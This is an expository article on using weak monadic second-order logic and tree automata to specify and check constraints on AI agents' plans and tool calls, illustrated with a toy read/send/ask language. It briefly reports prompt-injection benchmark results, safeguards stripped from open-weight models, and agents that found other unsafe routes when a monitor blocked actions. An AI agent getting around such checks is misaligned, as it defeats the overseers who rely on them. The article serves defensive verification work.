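# Weak monadic second-order logic over finite trees as a specification language for constraints on AI model outputs

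## Model outputs as trees, and what a checkable constraint on them would be

Weak monadic second-order logic over finite trees (weak MSO for short) is a formal language for expressing properties of trees, where a tree has a root node, branches below it, and a label on every node. A formula can refer to individual nodes and to finite sets of nodes, but not to arbitrary relations between nodes. This restriction gives the logic an unusual guarantee, known since the late 1960s, that a program can convert any sentence into a finite tree automaton. The automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a tree from the leaves to the root and accepts exactly the trees for which the sentence is true. A program can then answer questions about all the trees a sentence allows in finite time, even if there are infinitely many of them.

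Weak monadic second-order logic is decades older than language models. It is relevant to AI safety because much of what these models now write is structured text, such as requests to send an email, programs that move files, and plans with many steps. Software turns such text into a tree before acting on it. Suppose a company wants its AI agent never to email an outsider after opening a private file unless the user agrees. An engineer could in principle write that rule as a formula about trees and use an automaton to check outputs against it. How much this would improve safety depends on which outputs are trees and on what people mean by a "verifiable" constraint.

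### From tokens to trees

A language model writes in tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the pick is a special end token. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write the probability of a whole response *s* = *t*₁…*t*ₙ to a prompt *p* as the product of these steps:

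μ(*s*) = P(*t*₁ | *p*) · P(*t*₂ | *p* *t*₁) · … · P(*t*ₙ | *p* *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

This product contains no tree. Token boundaries may not even match the boundaries of words and symbols in the model's output language.

The tree comes from a grammar, a finite set of rules for building well-formed texts out of parts. The grammars here are context-free, meaning each rule rewrites a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it. A parser applies the rules to a text and returns either a parse tree, which records how the parts fit together, or a failure. Most software then removes brackets and semicolons from the tree. Below, "parse tree" refers to both the full and the reduced versions.

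A tool call is a structured request by a model that the developer's application carries out. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the developer describes each tool with a schema, and the model responds with the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a text format of nested objects and lists. One of OpenAI's examples is a weather tool that takes a location and a unit. A call to it can be represented as a tree with `get_weather` at the root and two children, `location` and `units`. The `units` node has one leaf below it, either `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. The `location` node has a string below it, which is harder to represent because a tree automaton needs a finite set of labels and there are infinitely many possible strings. An engineer can use the single label `string` and lose the content, or spell out the location's name as a chain of character nodes, which works until a rule has to compare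 two such chains.

Programs parse into trees in the same way, since every programming language has a grammar. Anthropic documents a mode in which its model Claude writes Python code that calls tools as functions, with several calls in one program and ordinary computation between them. Such a program is a plan, meaning an output that lists or combines several tool calls before any of them runs.

Other developers have designed languages just for plans. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a model writes one complete plan in JSON before any tool runs. The language has six kinds of step: loading a stored result, calling a tool, passing untrusted text to an isolated second model, showing something to the user, branching, and looping. A branching step contains two further plans and a looping step contains one, so plans can nest to any depth and every plan is a finite tree. Girrens and Wang deliberately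 left out arithmetic, text templates and user-defined functions so that a checker can determine from the syntax alone which steps depend on which.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, a more usual representation in this field than a tree. It defines a safety property as a formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of events. A sequence is a tree without branching, so representing plans as trees loses nothing and adds nesting, which can show that an action is "inside the part that the user approved". In some plan languages, though, the tree does not reliably show what will happen. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) represents plans as directed graphs whose states transfer control with `goto`. The source text of such a plan still parses, but its tree lists the states side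 by side, and the order of execution depends on where each `goto` leads. Tree constraints suit languages like that of Girrens and Wang, where the layout of the text matches the order of events.

### A small plan language and one rule

A constraint is a yes-or-no condition on an output, or mathematically a function from trees to true or false. Text that fails to parse counts as false, as it does in *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A policy is the set of constraints in force for an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write a policy as rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask for confirmation first. Each of these rules concerns the use of a specified tool, but many safety rules concern combinations of calls. For example, He and colleagues formalise an airline's rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after an earlier call has confirmed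 that the passenger has not flown any part of that reservation.

A toy language is enough to show how such rules work on trees. It has two grammar rules:

```
plan → step | plan ";" step
step → "read" | "send" | "skip" | "ask(" plan ")"
```

Here `read` opens a private file, `send` emails an outsider, `skip` does nothing, and `ask` runs the plan in its brackets only if the user approves. The trees use five labels. A `seq` node stands for a semicolon and runs its two children from left to right. An `ask` node has one child, and `read`, `send` and `skip` are leaves. Because the first rule recurses only on the left, every plan has exactly one tree.

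The running constraint is: *a send that comes after a read must lie inside an ask.*

| Plan | Tree | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| `send; read` | seq(send, read) | yes, the send comes first |
| `read; send` | seq(read, send) | no |
| `read; skip; ask(send)` | seq(seq(read, skip), ask(send)) | yes |
| `ask(read); send` | seq(ask(read), send) | no, the ask covers only the read |
| `ask(read; send)` | ask(seq(read, send)) | yes |

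In `ask(read); send`, the file stays closed if the user declines, and the email is then harmless. The plan still fails because the constraint applies to the plan as written, before anyone knows the user's answer. Girrens and Wang's checker is conservative in the same way and analyses both arms of every branch. In `ask(read; send)`, the user approves once, before the file opens, and has not seen what will be sent. A stricter constraint would require approval between reading and sending, but the sentence in italics does not.

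The rule is also too broad, since it forbids `read; send` even when the email is a lunch invitation. Girrens and Wang attach confidentiality labels to values and track them from variable to variable, so their confidentiality check refuses a call only when its inputs, or a decision that led to it, depend on information too confidential for that tool. A separate integrity check tracks trustworthiness labels in the same way and can refuse a call on its own. The toy language can't support this tracking because it has no variables.

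### What "verifiable" can mean

People use the word for at least five different achievements, and weak MSO helps with them to very different degrees.

The most modest use of such a constraint is to check one finished output. In weak MSO, the automaton for a formula decides whether a tree meets the constraint in a single pass. Checking a plan with branches covers more than checking a log of one run, because the plan represents many possible runs. The practical value of the check depends on what happens after it rejects an output. Girrens and Wang tested their checker on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to malicious instructions in the data they read. Under the attack they used, the attackers' success rate fell to zero. With no attack, however, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checker rejected plans that fed untrusted tool results into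 actions requiring trusted input. Their system never returns a rejected plan to the model for repair, since an attacker could exploit that feedback. The system built by He and colleagues does return diagnostics, and it also blocks forbidden calls at run time. On 207 tasks from three other benchmarks, they report no violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives. Because the two studies used different tasks and threat models, their results do not show how much of the difference in task success is due to repair.

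The main advantage of weak MSO is that an algorithm can answer questions about all the trees a grammar allows: whether the grammar already guarantees the constraint, whether a new version of a policy permits anything the old one forbade, and whether any plan can satisfy the policy. A dozen lines of Python could check one tree, but no amount of testing can establish a guarantee for infinitely many. When a property fails, the algorithm can return a concrete tree that shows the failure. In the toy language, for example, the grammar does not guarantee the constraint, because it allows `read; send`. Richer constraint languages may have no such algorithm. Nagy and colleagues note that whether a set of programs contains one that meets a constraint is undecidable in general, even when a checker can decide the constraint for each program separately.

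A third achievement is a guarantee that the model produces only permitted outputs. Constrained decoding provides this by blocking, at each step, the tokens after which no permitted output could follow. The text so far is then always a completable prefix, a partial output that some continuation would turn into a permitted one. In the toy language, after a top-level `read;`, the decoder would block `send` and leave `ask(` available. Developers already use constrained decoding to enforce formats. OpenAI offers a strict mode that holds tool calls to their schema, and it lets developers supply a context-free grammar for a tool's input. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a library compiles the required format into an automaton that runs alongside the model. Weak MSO provides only part of such a guarantee, because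 its automaton reads whole trees from the leaves up while a decoder sees tokens from left to right, so an engineer has to build something that connects the two. The guarantee also holds only while the decoder is in place, and Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights of an open model can remove such filters.

They therefore study the model itself, computing bounds on the total probability that its response to a given prompt meets a condition. These bounds are certain rather than statistical. Their program repeatedly takes the most probable sequence it has not yet resolved. If the sequence is incomplete, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its one-token extensions. If it is complete, a test classifies it as good or bad. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses found good so far, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of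 those found bad. Suppose a model answers a prompt with `read; ask(send)` with probability 0.6 and with `read; send` with probability 0.1, and the program has not resolved the remaining 0.3. The probability that the plan meets the running constraint is then between 0.6 and 0.9. An operator who requires 0.95 can already stop the computation and call the prompt risky, since the upper bound is too low.

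Across three safety tasks and five open models, Wadhwa and colleagues certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier. Their method accepts any deterministic test of a complete response, so a weak MSO formula could serve as the test. The formula would not help with exploring the model's probabilities, which is the hard part.

A formula about the output tree cannot by itself establish the output's effect on the world, which is what most people ultimately care about. A tree with an `ask` node in the right place protects nobody if the software behind `ask` approves everything by default, or if the tool behind `read` secretly uploads the file. The system built by He and colleagues makes such assumptions explicit as tool contracts, which state what must hold before a call and what will hold after it. When a tool's result breaks its contract, the system aborts the run,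 because the earlier verification of the plan is no longer valid. Blocking bad actions does not by itself produce good outcomes either. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of tool-using agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study that has not yet been replicated.

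A literature search in December 2026 found no published system that compiles weak MSO into constraints on a language model's outputs. The nearest precedent on the logic side is *YakYak*, in which Damgaard, Klarlund and Schwartzbach compile logical formulas about parse trees into tree automata inside a conventional parser, with no language model involved. On the model side, Nagy and colleagues constrain syntax trees while a model is writing, but they use hand-written pruning functions instead of formulas. *SafeTree* (2025) presents a policy language for trees that compiles to automata with a stack, but its trees record calls between the small services that make up a web application.

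## Weak monadic second-order logic on finite trees

The toy language's running constraint is that a send after a read must lie inside an ask. Weak MSO has no built-in symbols for "after" or "inside", but an engineer can define both from more basic ones.

### Syntax and meaning

Formulas contain two kinds of variable. Lower-case letters such as x and y stand for single nodes of a tree, and capitals such as X stand for sets of nodes. The basic formulas are these:

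| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| `send(x)` | node x has the label `send` (and likewise for every other label) |
| `left(x,y)` | y is the left child of x |
| `right(x,y)` | y is the right child of x |
| `x = y` | x and y are the same node |
| `x ∈ X` | node x belongs to the set X |

An only child, such as the plan under an `ask`, counts as a left child. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if), and with the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). Quantifiers can govern either kind of variable, so ∃x means that some node makes the rest of the formula true, and ∃X means that some set of nodes does. For instance, ∃x∃y(ask(x) ∧ left(x,y) ∧ send(y)) is true of a plan if some `ask` has a `send` directly below it. Quantifiers govern all its variables, so this formula is a sentence, meaning that it is either true or false of any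 given tree.

First-order logic quantifies only over individuals, while second-order logic also quantifies over sets or relations. "Monadic" means that the second-order quantifiers range only over sets of nodes, not over relations between nodes. A formula can still use a particular relation that it can define, such as "inside" below, but it can't quantify over all the ways of pairing each `send` with its own `ask`.

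"Weak" means that formulas can quantify only over finite sets. The restriction matters on infinite trees, but every set of nodes in a finite tree is finite, so every sentence has the same truth value in weak and full MSO. *Logics for XML* (2008) gives this as the reason the weak logic is enough for XML, a text format of nested tags. XML documents can be arbitrarily deep, but each one is finite. The same holds for any output that a model has finished writing.

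### The running constraint as a formula

A `send` lies inside an `ask` if the `ask` is somewhere above it in the tree, at any distance. The relations `left` and `right` cover only one step, and set variables bridge the gap:

```
child(x,y)  :=  left(x,y) ∨ right(x,y)
closed(X)   :=  ∀u∀v((u ∈ X ∧ child(u,v)) → v ∈ X)
above(x,y)  :=  ¬(x = y) ∧ ∀X((x ∈ X ∧ closed(X)) → y ∈ X)
```

A set is closed if it contains all the children of its members. A closed set that contains x must therefore contain all the descendants of x. If y is a descendant of x, every such set contains y, so the formula is true. If y is not a descendant of x, the set made up of x and its descendants is closed and does not contain y, so the formula is false.

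For "after", the formula looks for a node where the paths to the two points part:

```
within(x,u)  :=  x = u ∨ above(u,x)
before(x,y)  :=  ∃z∃u∃v(left(z,u) ∧ right(z,v) ∧ within(x,u) ∧ within(y,v))
```

Here z has x somewhere under its left child and y somewhere under its right child, where "under" includes the child itself. Only `seq` nodes have two children in the toy language, and they run the left one first, so `before` matches the order of execution. The running constraint is then:

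```
∀x∀y((read(x) ∧ send(y) ∧ before(x,y)) → ∃z(ask(z) ∧ above(z,y)))
```

The plan `ask(read); send` has the tree seq(ask(read), send). The `read` is under the left child of the root and the `send` is the right child, so `before` holds. The only `ask` is not above the `send`, so the sentence is false. In `send; read`, no `read` comes before a `send`, so the sentence is vacuously true.

To require approval between the read and the send, we add the condition ∃z(ask(z) ∧ above(z,y) ∧ ¬above(z,x)) to the end of the formula. An `ask` that is above the `send` but not above the earlier `read` must be to the right of the `read`, so the user answers after the file is opened. The plan `ask(read; send)` now fails, and `ask(read; ask(send))` passes.

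The definition of `before` needs two changes for a plan language with branches and loops, like that of Girrens and Wang. If a branch node keeps its two arms as left and right children, the definition above puts a `read` in one arm before a `send` in the other, although no run does both. Adding seq(z) to the definition removes that error. The definition also misses orderings that loops create. In a loop around `send; read`, the second pass sends after the first has read. An engineer can cover this case by also counting any `read` and `send` that have a common loop node above them.

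### What set variables add

The running constraint uses a set variable only in the definition of `above`. The definition needs one because no first-order formula defines `above` from the child relations alone, as Libkin notes in *Logics for Unranked Trees*. A logic with `above` as a basic relation can express the whole constraint using only node variables.

Damgaard and colleagues designed YakYak in this way, with an ancestor relation and no set variables. One of their examples is a small subset of HTML in which no link may contain another link. In the notation used here, the rule is ∀x∀y((link(x) ∧ link(y)) → ¬above(x,y)). Building this rule into the grammar doubles the grammar's size, because every construct needs a second version that cannot contain links. With two more rules, one limiting lists to a depth of three and one on bold text in links, the grammar would need more than 100 nonterminals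 (the symbols that its productions rewrite), whereas all three rules are short first-order formulas.

Set variables become necessary when a formula has to keep track of a result at every node. Suppose an agent may make a payment only if an approval condition is true, and the condition combines people's answers with "and" and "or" to any depth. The tree or(and(yes, no), yes) could record that the accountant agreed, the lawyer refused and the director agreed. The following sentence is true exactly when the condition is, where root(x) means that x is no node's child:

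```
∃X( ∀x(root(x) → x ∈ X)
  ∧ ∀x(x ∈ X ↔ ( yes(x)
               ∨ (and(x) ∧ ∀y(child(x,y) → y ∈ X))
               ∨ (or(x)  ∧ ∃y(child(x,y) ∧ y ∈ X)) )))
```

The sentence existentially quantifies over a set X, which represents the nodes that evaluate to true, and constrains X at each node. In the example, X contains the two `yes` leaves and the `or` at the root, but not the `and`. No other set satisfies these constraints, because the labels determine which leaves belong to X, and the children of every other node determine whether that node belongs.

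*Some connections between universal algebra and logics for trees* (Bojańczyk and Michalewski, 2017) uses this example to separate the logics. First-order logic cannot define the true conditions, even with `above` as a basic relation. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) gives the same result for trees whose nodes can have any number of unordered children. Chain logic, an intermediate system, cannot define the true conditions either. Its set variables range only over sets of nodes that lie on a single path down the tree, whereas the nodes that evaluate to true can be spread over many branches.

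The difficulty comes from unlimited switching between `and` and `or`. If no `and` lies below an `or`, the condition is true exactly when the root and every child of an `and` each have a `yes` at or below them, which is a first-order property. A similar formula exists for any fixed number of switches. A company whose approval rules have at most two levels therefore doesn't need sets to express the condition.

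There may be no general test for whether a constraint can be written without set variables. In *Some Remarks on First-Order Definable Tree Languages*, Blumensath (2024) describes deciding whether a given regular tree language has a first-order definition as a problem that had been open for 40 years. He found some necessary conditions and some sufficient ones that a program can check, but none that is both. An engineer working in weak MSO can ignore the question and use a set variable whenever it is convenient.

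### WS2S, the form that tools implement

MONA, the best-known tool for this logic on trees, works with a version called WS2S, the weak monadic second-order logic of two successors. All its formulas are interpreted over the same infinite binary tree, in which every position has two successors, a left child and a right child. Each position is named by the path from the root, so ε is the root, L its left child and RL the left child of its right child. *Automata Terms in a Lazy WSkS Decision Procedure (Technical Report)* (Havlena, Holík and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal form with set variables only. Its basic formulas are X ⊆ Y, X = S_L(Y) and X = S_R(Y), where S_L(Y) contains the left child of every position in Y and S_R(Y) the right child. A node is then represented by a set variable constrained to have exactly one member.

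The infinite tree has no labels, so a plan enters a formula as a tuple of finite sets, one for each label. The plan `read; ask(send)`, with the tree seq(read, ask(send)), becomes the five sets in the columns of this table:

| Position | Seq | Ask | Read | Send | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

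All other positions have a 0 in every column. To translate the running constraint, an engineer replaces `send(x)` with x ∈ Send and does the same for the other labels. The sentence becomes a formula with five free variables, and the plans that meet the constraint are the values of those variables that make the formula true.

Most choices of five finite sets do not encode a plan, so a second formula must describe the ones that do. Let T be the union of the five sets. The sets must not overlap, T must contain the root, and the parent of every other position in T must also be in T. A position labelled `seq` has both children in T, one labelled `ask` has only its left child in T, and one with any other label has neither. In the toy grammar, the right child of a `seq` also cannot be another `seq`. Damgaard and colleagues conjoin a formula of this kind with every constraint, including the intermediate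 ones, so that the automata do not grow to handle trees that no parser would produce.

Definitions written for finite trees can fail in the infinite tree. *Verification of Component-based Systems with Recursive Architectures* (2021) points out that a nonempty finite set cannot contain the child of each of its members. If an engineer copied `closed` into WS2S unchanged, no set containing x would be closed, so `above` would hold between any two different nodes. The running constraint would then accept `ask(skip); read; send`, because it would treat the `ask` as above the `send`. Restricting the quantifiers to T fixes this, because `closed` then requires only the children that belong to the plan.

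### JSON arrays and objects as binary trees

A JSON array can have any number of elements and an object any number of keys, while WS2S allows two children per node. The standard solution keeps every node but rearranges the links. The left child of a node in the binary tree is its first child in the original, and the right child is its next sibling. *XML Static Analyzer User Manual* (2008) defines the encoding with a short recursive function:

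```
f(σ(h), h')  =  σ(f(h), f(h'))
f(ε)         =  ε
```

Here σ is the label of a node, h is the list of its children, h' is the list of siblings after it, and ε is the empty list. A reverse function recovers the original tree from the encoding.

Consider the tool call `{"tool": "send", "to": ["ann", "bob"]}`. Its tree has an object node `obj` with two key nodes below it, `tool` and `to`. The value of the first is a leaf `send`, and the value of the second is an array node `arr` with two strings, whose content the tree drops. The binary version links the same seven nodes as follows:

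| Node | Left child (first child) | Right child (next sibling) |
|---|---|---|
| `obj` | `tool` | none |
| `tool` | `send` | `to` |
| `send` | none | none |
| `to` | `arr` | none |
| `arr` | first `string` | none |
| first `string` | none | second `string` |
| second `string` | none | none |

An engineer must also translate the relations in a formula. In the binary tree, a node's later siblings hang below it on the right. If a JSON plan lists an `ask` and then, as a separate step, a `send`, the binary relation `above` holds between them even though the approval does not cover the email. A constraint that used it would let the email through. The original relations need their own definitions:

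```
aboveJ(x,y)   :=  ∃u(left(x,u) ∧ within(y,u))
beforeJ(x,y)  :=  ∃u∃v(right(u,v) ∧ (x = u ∨ aboveJ(u,x)) ∧ within(y,v))
```

The descendants of x in the original tree are exactly the nodes at or below its left child in the binary tree, which gives `aboveJ`. For `beforeJ`, u is x or one of its ancestors in the original tree, and y is a later sibling of u or a descendant of such a sibling in that tree.

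The order of keys raises a separate problem. *JSON* (Bourhis, Reutter and colleagues, 2017) models an object as an unordered collection of values that software reaches by key, and an array as a collection it reaches by position. But text has to put the keys in some order, and the parse tree keeps that order. Writing `to` first in the same tool call gives a different binary tree, and a constraint should give the same verdict on both trees. Libkin calls a formula invariant if its truth doesn't depend on the order of siblings. One way to ensure this for objects is to refer to keys only by name. For example, if a plan format has the keys `first` and `then`, the formula should treat what is under `first` as earlier, wherever the model wrote it. If the formula used `beforeJ` instead, the verdict could depend on which key the model wrote first.

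Removing sibling order can weaken the logic. Libkin reports that, on unordered trees in general, order-invariant formulas can test whether the size of a set is divisible by a given number, and that MSO without an order needs such tests added to be equally expressive. JSON objects avoid this loss if their keys are distinct and come from a fixed finite list, because a formula can then define an alphabetical order on the keys.

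It may be simpler to sort the keys before the check. In *Validating Streaming JSON Documents with Learned VPAs*, Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2022) translate JSON schemas into grammars, where an object with n keys needs a rule for each of the n! possible orders. Their checkers are visibly pushdown automata, which use a stack to read a tree as bracketed text from left to right. Fixing a single key order can make such an automaton exponentially smaller. Bruyère et al. mention that the JSON standard permits duplicate keys, but they follow common practice and assume there are none. This isn't safe to assume of a model's output, but a policy can enforce it, since a first-order formula can forbid two keys with the same label in one object.

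### The precedent in linguistics

In the 1990s, linguists used this logic to write constraints on parse trees of natural-language sentences. Morawietz and Cornell, in *Representing Constraints with Automata*, credit Rogers (1994) with showing that it suits Principles and Parameters, a family of grammatical theories that describe a language through general conditions on trees more than through long lists of rules. Rogers took dominance and precedence as his basic relations, which correspond to `above` and `before`, and showed that his language and the one based on left and right children can be translated into each other.

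One notion that Morawietz and Cornell formalised is c-command, which linguists use to state, among other things, which noun a pronoun can refer to. A node x c-commands y if every node above x is also above y, and x is neither y nor above y. They wrote a one-directional version, in which x also precedes y and y does not c-command x, as a formula of a few lines, and their compiler turned it into a tree automaton with five states. The automaton for a local version, which allows no node of a specified kind to intervene between x and y, also had five states. They deliberately transcribed the textbook definition instead of using a shorter formula, but this did not affect the result because the compiler reduces every automaton to the smallest equivalent one.

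Morawietz and Cornell thought it almost certainly infeasible to compile a whole realistic grammar into a single automaton, because the computation required can grow explosively with the formula. They suggested compiling individual constraints instead and using the automata to filter parse trees generated by another program. Checking a language model's plans would work the same way. The model would produce the trees, and a few small automata would reject those that break a rule.

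## Why every formula has an equivalent tree automaton, and every automaton a formula

Morawietz and Cornell's compiler could turn c-command into a five-state automaton because a general procedure converts any weak MSO formula into an equivalent tree automaton. The procedure starts with small automata for the basic formulas, then applies an operation on automata for each connective and quantifier. Every automaton can also be translated into a formula, so formulas and automata can express exactly the same constraints.

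### Finite tree automata

A bottom-up finite tree automaton has a finite set of states, some of which are accepting, and a finite set of rules. A rule f(q₁,…,qₙ) → q lets a node labelled f take the state q if its children, from left to right, have the states q₁ to qₙ. A leaf has no children, so its rules have the form a → q, and every computation starts with them. A run assigns a state to each node of a tree according to the rules. The automaton accepts the tree if some run assigns an accepting state to the root. A set of trees is a regular tree language if some bottom-up finite tree automaton accepts exactly the trees in that set.

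Comon, Dauchet and colleagues (2008), in *Tree Automata Techniques and Applications*, the standard textbook, illustrate the definition with an automaton that evaluates Boolean expressions. Without their rules for "not", it evaluates the approval conditions discussed earlier, which combine people's answers with "and" and "or":

```
yes → T         no → F
and(T,T) → T    and(T,F) → F    and(F,T) → F    and(F,F) → F
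or(T,T) → T     or(T,F) → T     or(F,T) → T     or(F,F) → F
```

The only accepting state is T. In the tree or(and(yes, no), yes), the leaves take the states T, F and T, the `and` node takes F, and the root takes T, so the automaton accepts. The rules look like type declarations, and Comon and colleagues point out that a list of typed function declarations is a bottom-up tree automaton in a different notation, with types in place of states.

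An automaton is deterministic if no two of its rules have the same left-hand side, and complete if every combination of a label and child states has a rule. The automaton above is both, so every tree has exactly one run, and a program can compute that run in one pass. The parsers that Damgaard and colleagues generate with YakYak compute a node's state when they build the node, which takes a few microseconds for each constraint.

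A nondeterministic automaton can have several rules with the same left-hand side, so a tree can have many runs. The automaton accepts a tree if at least one run ends in an accepting state. Translating "there exists" produces such automata.

### The theorem and its origin

By the equivalence theorem, every weak MSO sentence has a finite tree automaton that accepts exactly the trees for which the sentence is true. Conversely, every finite tree automaton has a weak MSO sentence that is true of exactly the trees the automaton accepts. Both proofs are constructive, so a compiler can follow them to translate between sentences and automata.

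Büchi and Elgot had already settled the case of strings. Büchi then asked whether the weak second-order theory of two successors (WS2S), which today's tools use, is decidable, that is, whether a program can determine if any given sentence is true. *Tree Acceptors and Some of Their Applications* (Doner, 1967) proved that it is, and appeared as a journal article in 1970. *Generalized finite automata theory* (Thatcher and Wright, 1968) gave an essentially equivalent treatment. According to Doner, Thatcher and Wright found many of the results independently and were very close to the decidability theorem when a colleague told them of his proof.

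### From a formula to an automaton

A formula with a free variable, such as `send(y)`, is true or false only once y has a value. The construction records this value on the tree by adding one bit per free variable to each node's ordinary label. The bit for a set variable X is 1 at the members of X and 0 elsewhere. The bit for a node variable is 1 only at the node assigned to that variable. With two free variables, a `send` node can carry the bits 00, 01, 10 or 11, and the automaton treats these as four different labels.

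The automata for the basic formulas are small enough to write by hand. The one for X ⊆ Y, an example from Damgaard and colleagues, needs two states. It stays in its accepting state until some node has a 1 for X and a 0 for Y, and from there the rejecting state passes up to the root. Havlena and colleagues use three states to check that a set has exactly one member, which stand for no 1 so far, one, and more than one. The automaton for `send(y)` also requires the node with the 1 to be a `send`. The automaton for `left(x,y)` enters a special state at y and rejects unless the next node up is x, with y as its left child.

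Suppose A and B are the automata for two formulas. The product automaton runs both at once, so each of its states is a pair of one state from A and one from B. For "and", it accepts when both states in the pair are accepting. If a variable appears only in B's formula, A first needs two copies of each rule, one for each value of that variable's bit. For "or", the product accepts when at least one state in the pair is accepting. Comon and colleagues warn that both automata must be complete in this case. If B has no rule for some node, the product has none either, so it can reject a tree that A accepts.

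For "not", the construction swaps the accepting and rejecting states. This works only if the automaton is deterministic and complete. In a nondeterministic automaton, a tree may have one run that ends in an accepting state and another that does not. The automaton would then accept that tree both before and after the swap, so the formula and its negation would both seem to be true of it.

A node variable y must stand for exactly one node, but the complement of the automaton for `send(y)` also accepts trees in which the bit for y is 1 at two nodes or at none. Taking the product with the automaton for one-member sets excludes these trees.

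The formula ∃X φ is true of a tree if φ's automaton accepts the tree for some choice of the bits for X. Erasing those bits from the automaton's rules gives an automaton for ∃X φ. Two rules that differed only in the erased bit now have the same left-hand side but may lead to different states, so the new automaton is usually nondeterministic. Each of its runs corresponds to one choice of X, and it accepts if some choice works. The formula ∀X φ needs no separate construction because it is equivalent to ¬∃X ¬φ.

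Before the next negation, the compiler must make the automaton deterministic again, using the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is a set of old states. If a node has the label f and its children have the sets S₁,…,Sₙ, the node gets the set of all states q for which there is a rule f(q₁,…,qₙ) → q with each qᵢ in Sᵢ. By induction from the leaves, each node's set contains exactly the states that some run of the old automaton could give it. The new automaton accepts if the root's set contains an old accepting state. An automaton with k states has 2ᵏ sets of states, although Comon and colleagues note that many of them often never arise in practice.

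### When a set reaches outside the tree

The translation needs one more step for WS2S, because its sets lie in an infinite tree while the automaton reads a finite tree large enough to contain them. Adding nodes whose bits are all 0 gives a larger tree that encodes the same sets, so a correct automaton must accept either all the encodings of given sets or none.

Erasing a variable can break this condition. The formula ∃X(X = S_L(Y)) is true for every Y, because the left children of Y's members always form a set. If Y contains only the root, X contains only the position L, so the automaton for X = S_L(Y) accepts only trees that have a node at L to hold the 1 for X. After the bit for X is erased, the automaton still accepts a tree with an all-zero node at L but rejects the tree that has only a root, even though both trees encode the same Y. Negating this automaton would turn the false rejection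 into a false acceptance, and the compiler would report that ¬∃X(X = S_L(Y)) can be true.

Havlena and colleagues describe a solution that lets the automaton, after the erasure, also start in any state it could have reached by reading only nodes whose remaining bits are all 0. In the example, the automaton can then start directly below the root in the state it would have had after reading a node at L. Since there are finitely many states, a program can find the new starting states by applying the all-zero rules until no new states appear. Doner had proved a lemma for the same purpose, that a regular tree language remains regular when all-zero parts are added or removed.

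The adjustment does not affect a plan constraint whose quantifiers range only over T, the set of positions in the plan, because the erased set cannot contain positions outside the plan. A compiler for all of WS2S must still make the adjustment.

### The five states of the running constraint

To compile the running constraint, it helps to replace "for all" with negated existence:

```
¬∃x∃y( read(x) ∧ send(y) ∧ before(x,y) ∧ ¬∃z(ask(z) ∧ above(z,y)) )
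```

The innermost part is ask(z) ∧ above(z,y). Its automaton has three states, not counting one for subtrees that can no longer lead to acceptance: `none` for a subtree that contains neither y nor z, `y` for one that contains only y, and `both` for one in which z is an `ask` above y. Once z is erased, two rules apply to an `ask` directly above a subtree in state `y`. The automaton can stay in `y`, or treat the `ask` as z and move to `both`. The subset construction produces the sets {none}, {y} and {y, both}, and an `ask` lies above y exactly when the set at the root is {y, both}. Negating this and checking that y is a single node leaves {y} as the only accepting set.

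The compiler then forms the product with the automata for `read(x)`, `send(y)` and `before(x,y)`. Four useful states remain. The state `none` again means that the subtree contains neither of the two nodes, now x and y. In state `x` it contains x, which is a `read`. In state `y` it contains y, which is a `send` with no `ask` above it so far. In state `xy` it contains both, in that order. The two existential quantifiers stand next to each other, so the compiler can erase both bits without restoring determinism in between. These rules are left, where q stands for any of the four states:

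```
read → none or x      send → none or y      skip → none
ask(none) → none      ask(x) → x
seq(none,q) → q       seq(q,none) → q       seq(x,y) → xy
```

The only accepting state is `xy`, so this automaton accepts exactly the plans that violate the constraint. Each accepting run corresponds to one violating pair of a `read` and a `send`. The automaton has no rule for `ask(y)` or `ask(xy)`, because a pair does not violate the constraint if there is an `ask` above the `send`.

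The last subset construction gives five sets. All of them contain `none`, since a run can always place x and y elsewhere in the tree. Three bits are therefore enough to describe a set. They record whether it contains `x`, `y` and `xy`, and they have a direct meaning for the subtree:

- The first bit is 1 if the subtree contains a `read`.
- The second bit is 1 if it contains a `send` with no `ask` above it in the subtree.
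- The third bit is 1 if it contains such a `send` after a `read`.

The third bit can be 1 only if the first two are, so only five of the eight combinations occur.

| State | Set of old states | A plan in this state |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | `skip` |
| 100 | none, x | `read` |
| 010 | none, y | `send` |
| 110 | none, x, y | `send; read` |
| 111 | none, x, y, xy | `read; send` |

The outermost negation makes 111 the only rejecting state. The subset construction also supplies the rules, which are short if r, s and t stand for the three bits:

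```
read → 100      send → 010      skip → 000
ask(r,s,t)  →  (r, 0, 0)
seq((r₁,s₁,t₁), (r₂,s₂,t₂))  →  (r₁∨r₂,  s₁∨s₂,  t₁∨t₂∨(r₁∧s₂))
```

At a `seq`, each of the first two bits is 1 if it is 1 on either side. The third bit is 1 if either side contains an offending pair, or if the left side contains a `read` and the right side contains an unprotected `send`.

In `read; send`, the leaves have states 100 and 010. The `seq` node gets state 111 because its left side has a `read` and its right side has an unprotected `send`. The automaton therefore rejects the plan. The plan `ask(read; send)` contains the same subtree, also in state 111, but the `ask` node clears the second and third bits, so the root gets state 100, which is accepting.

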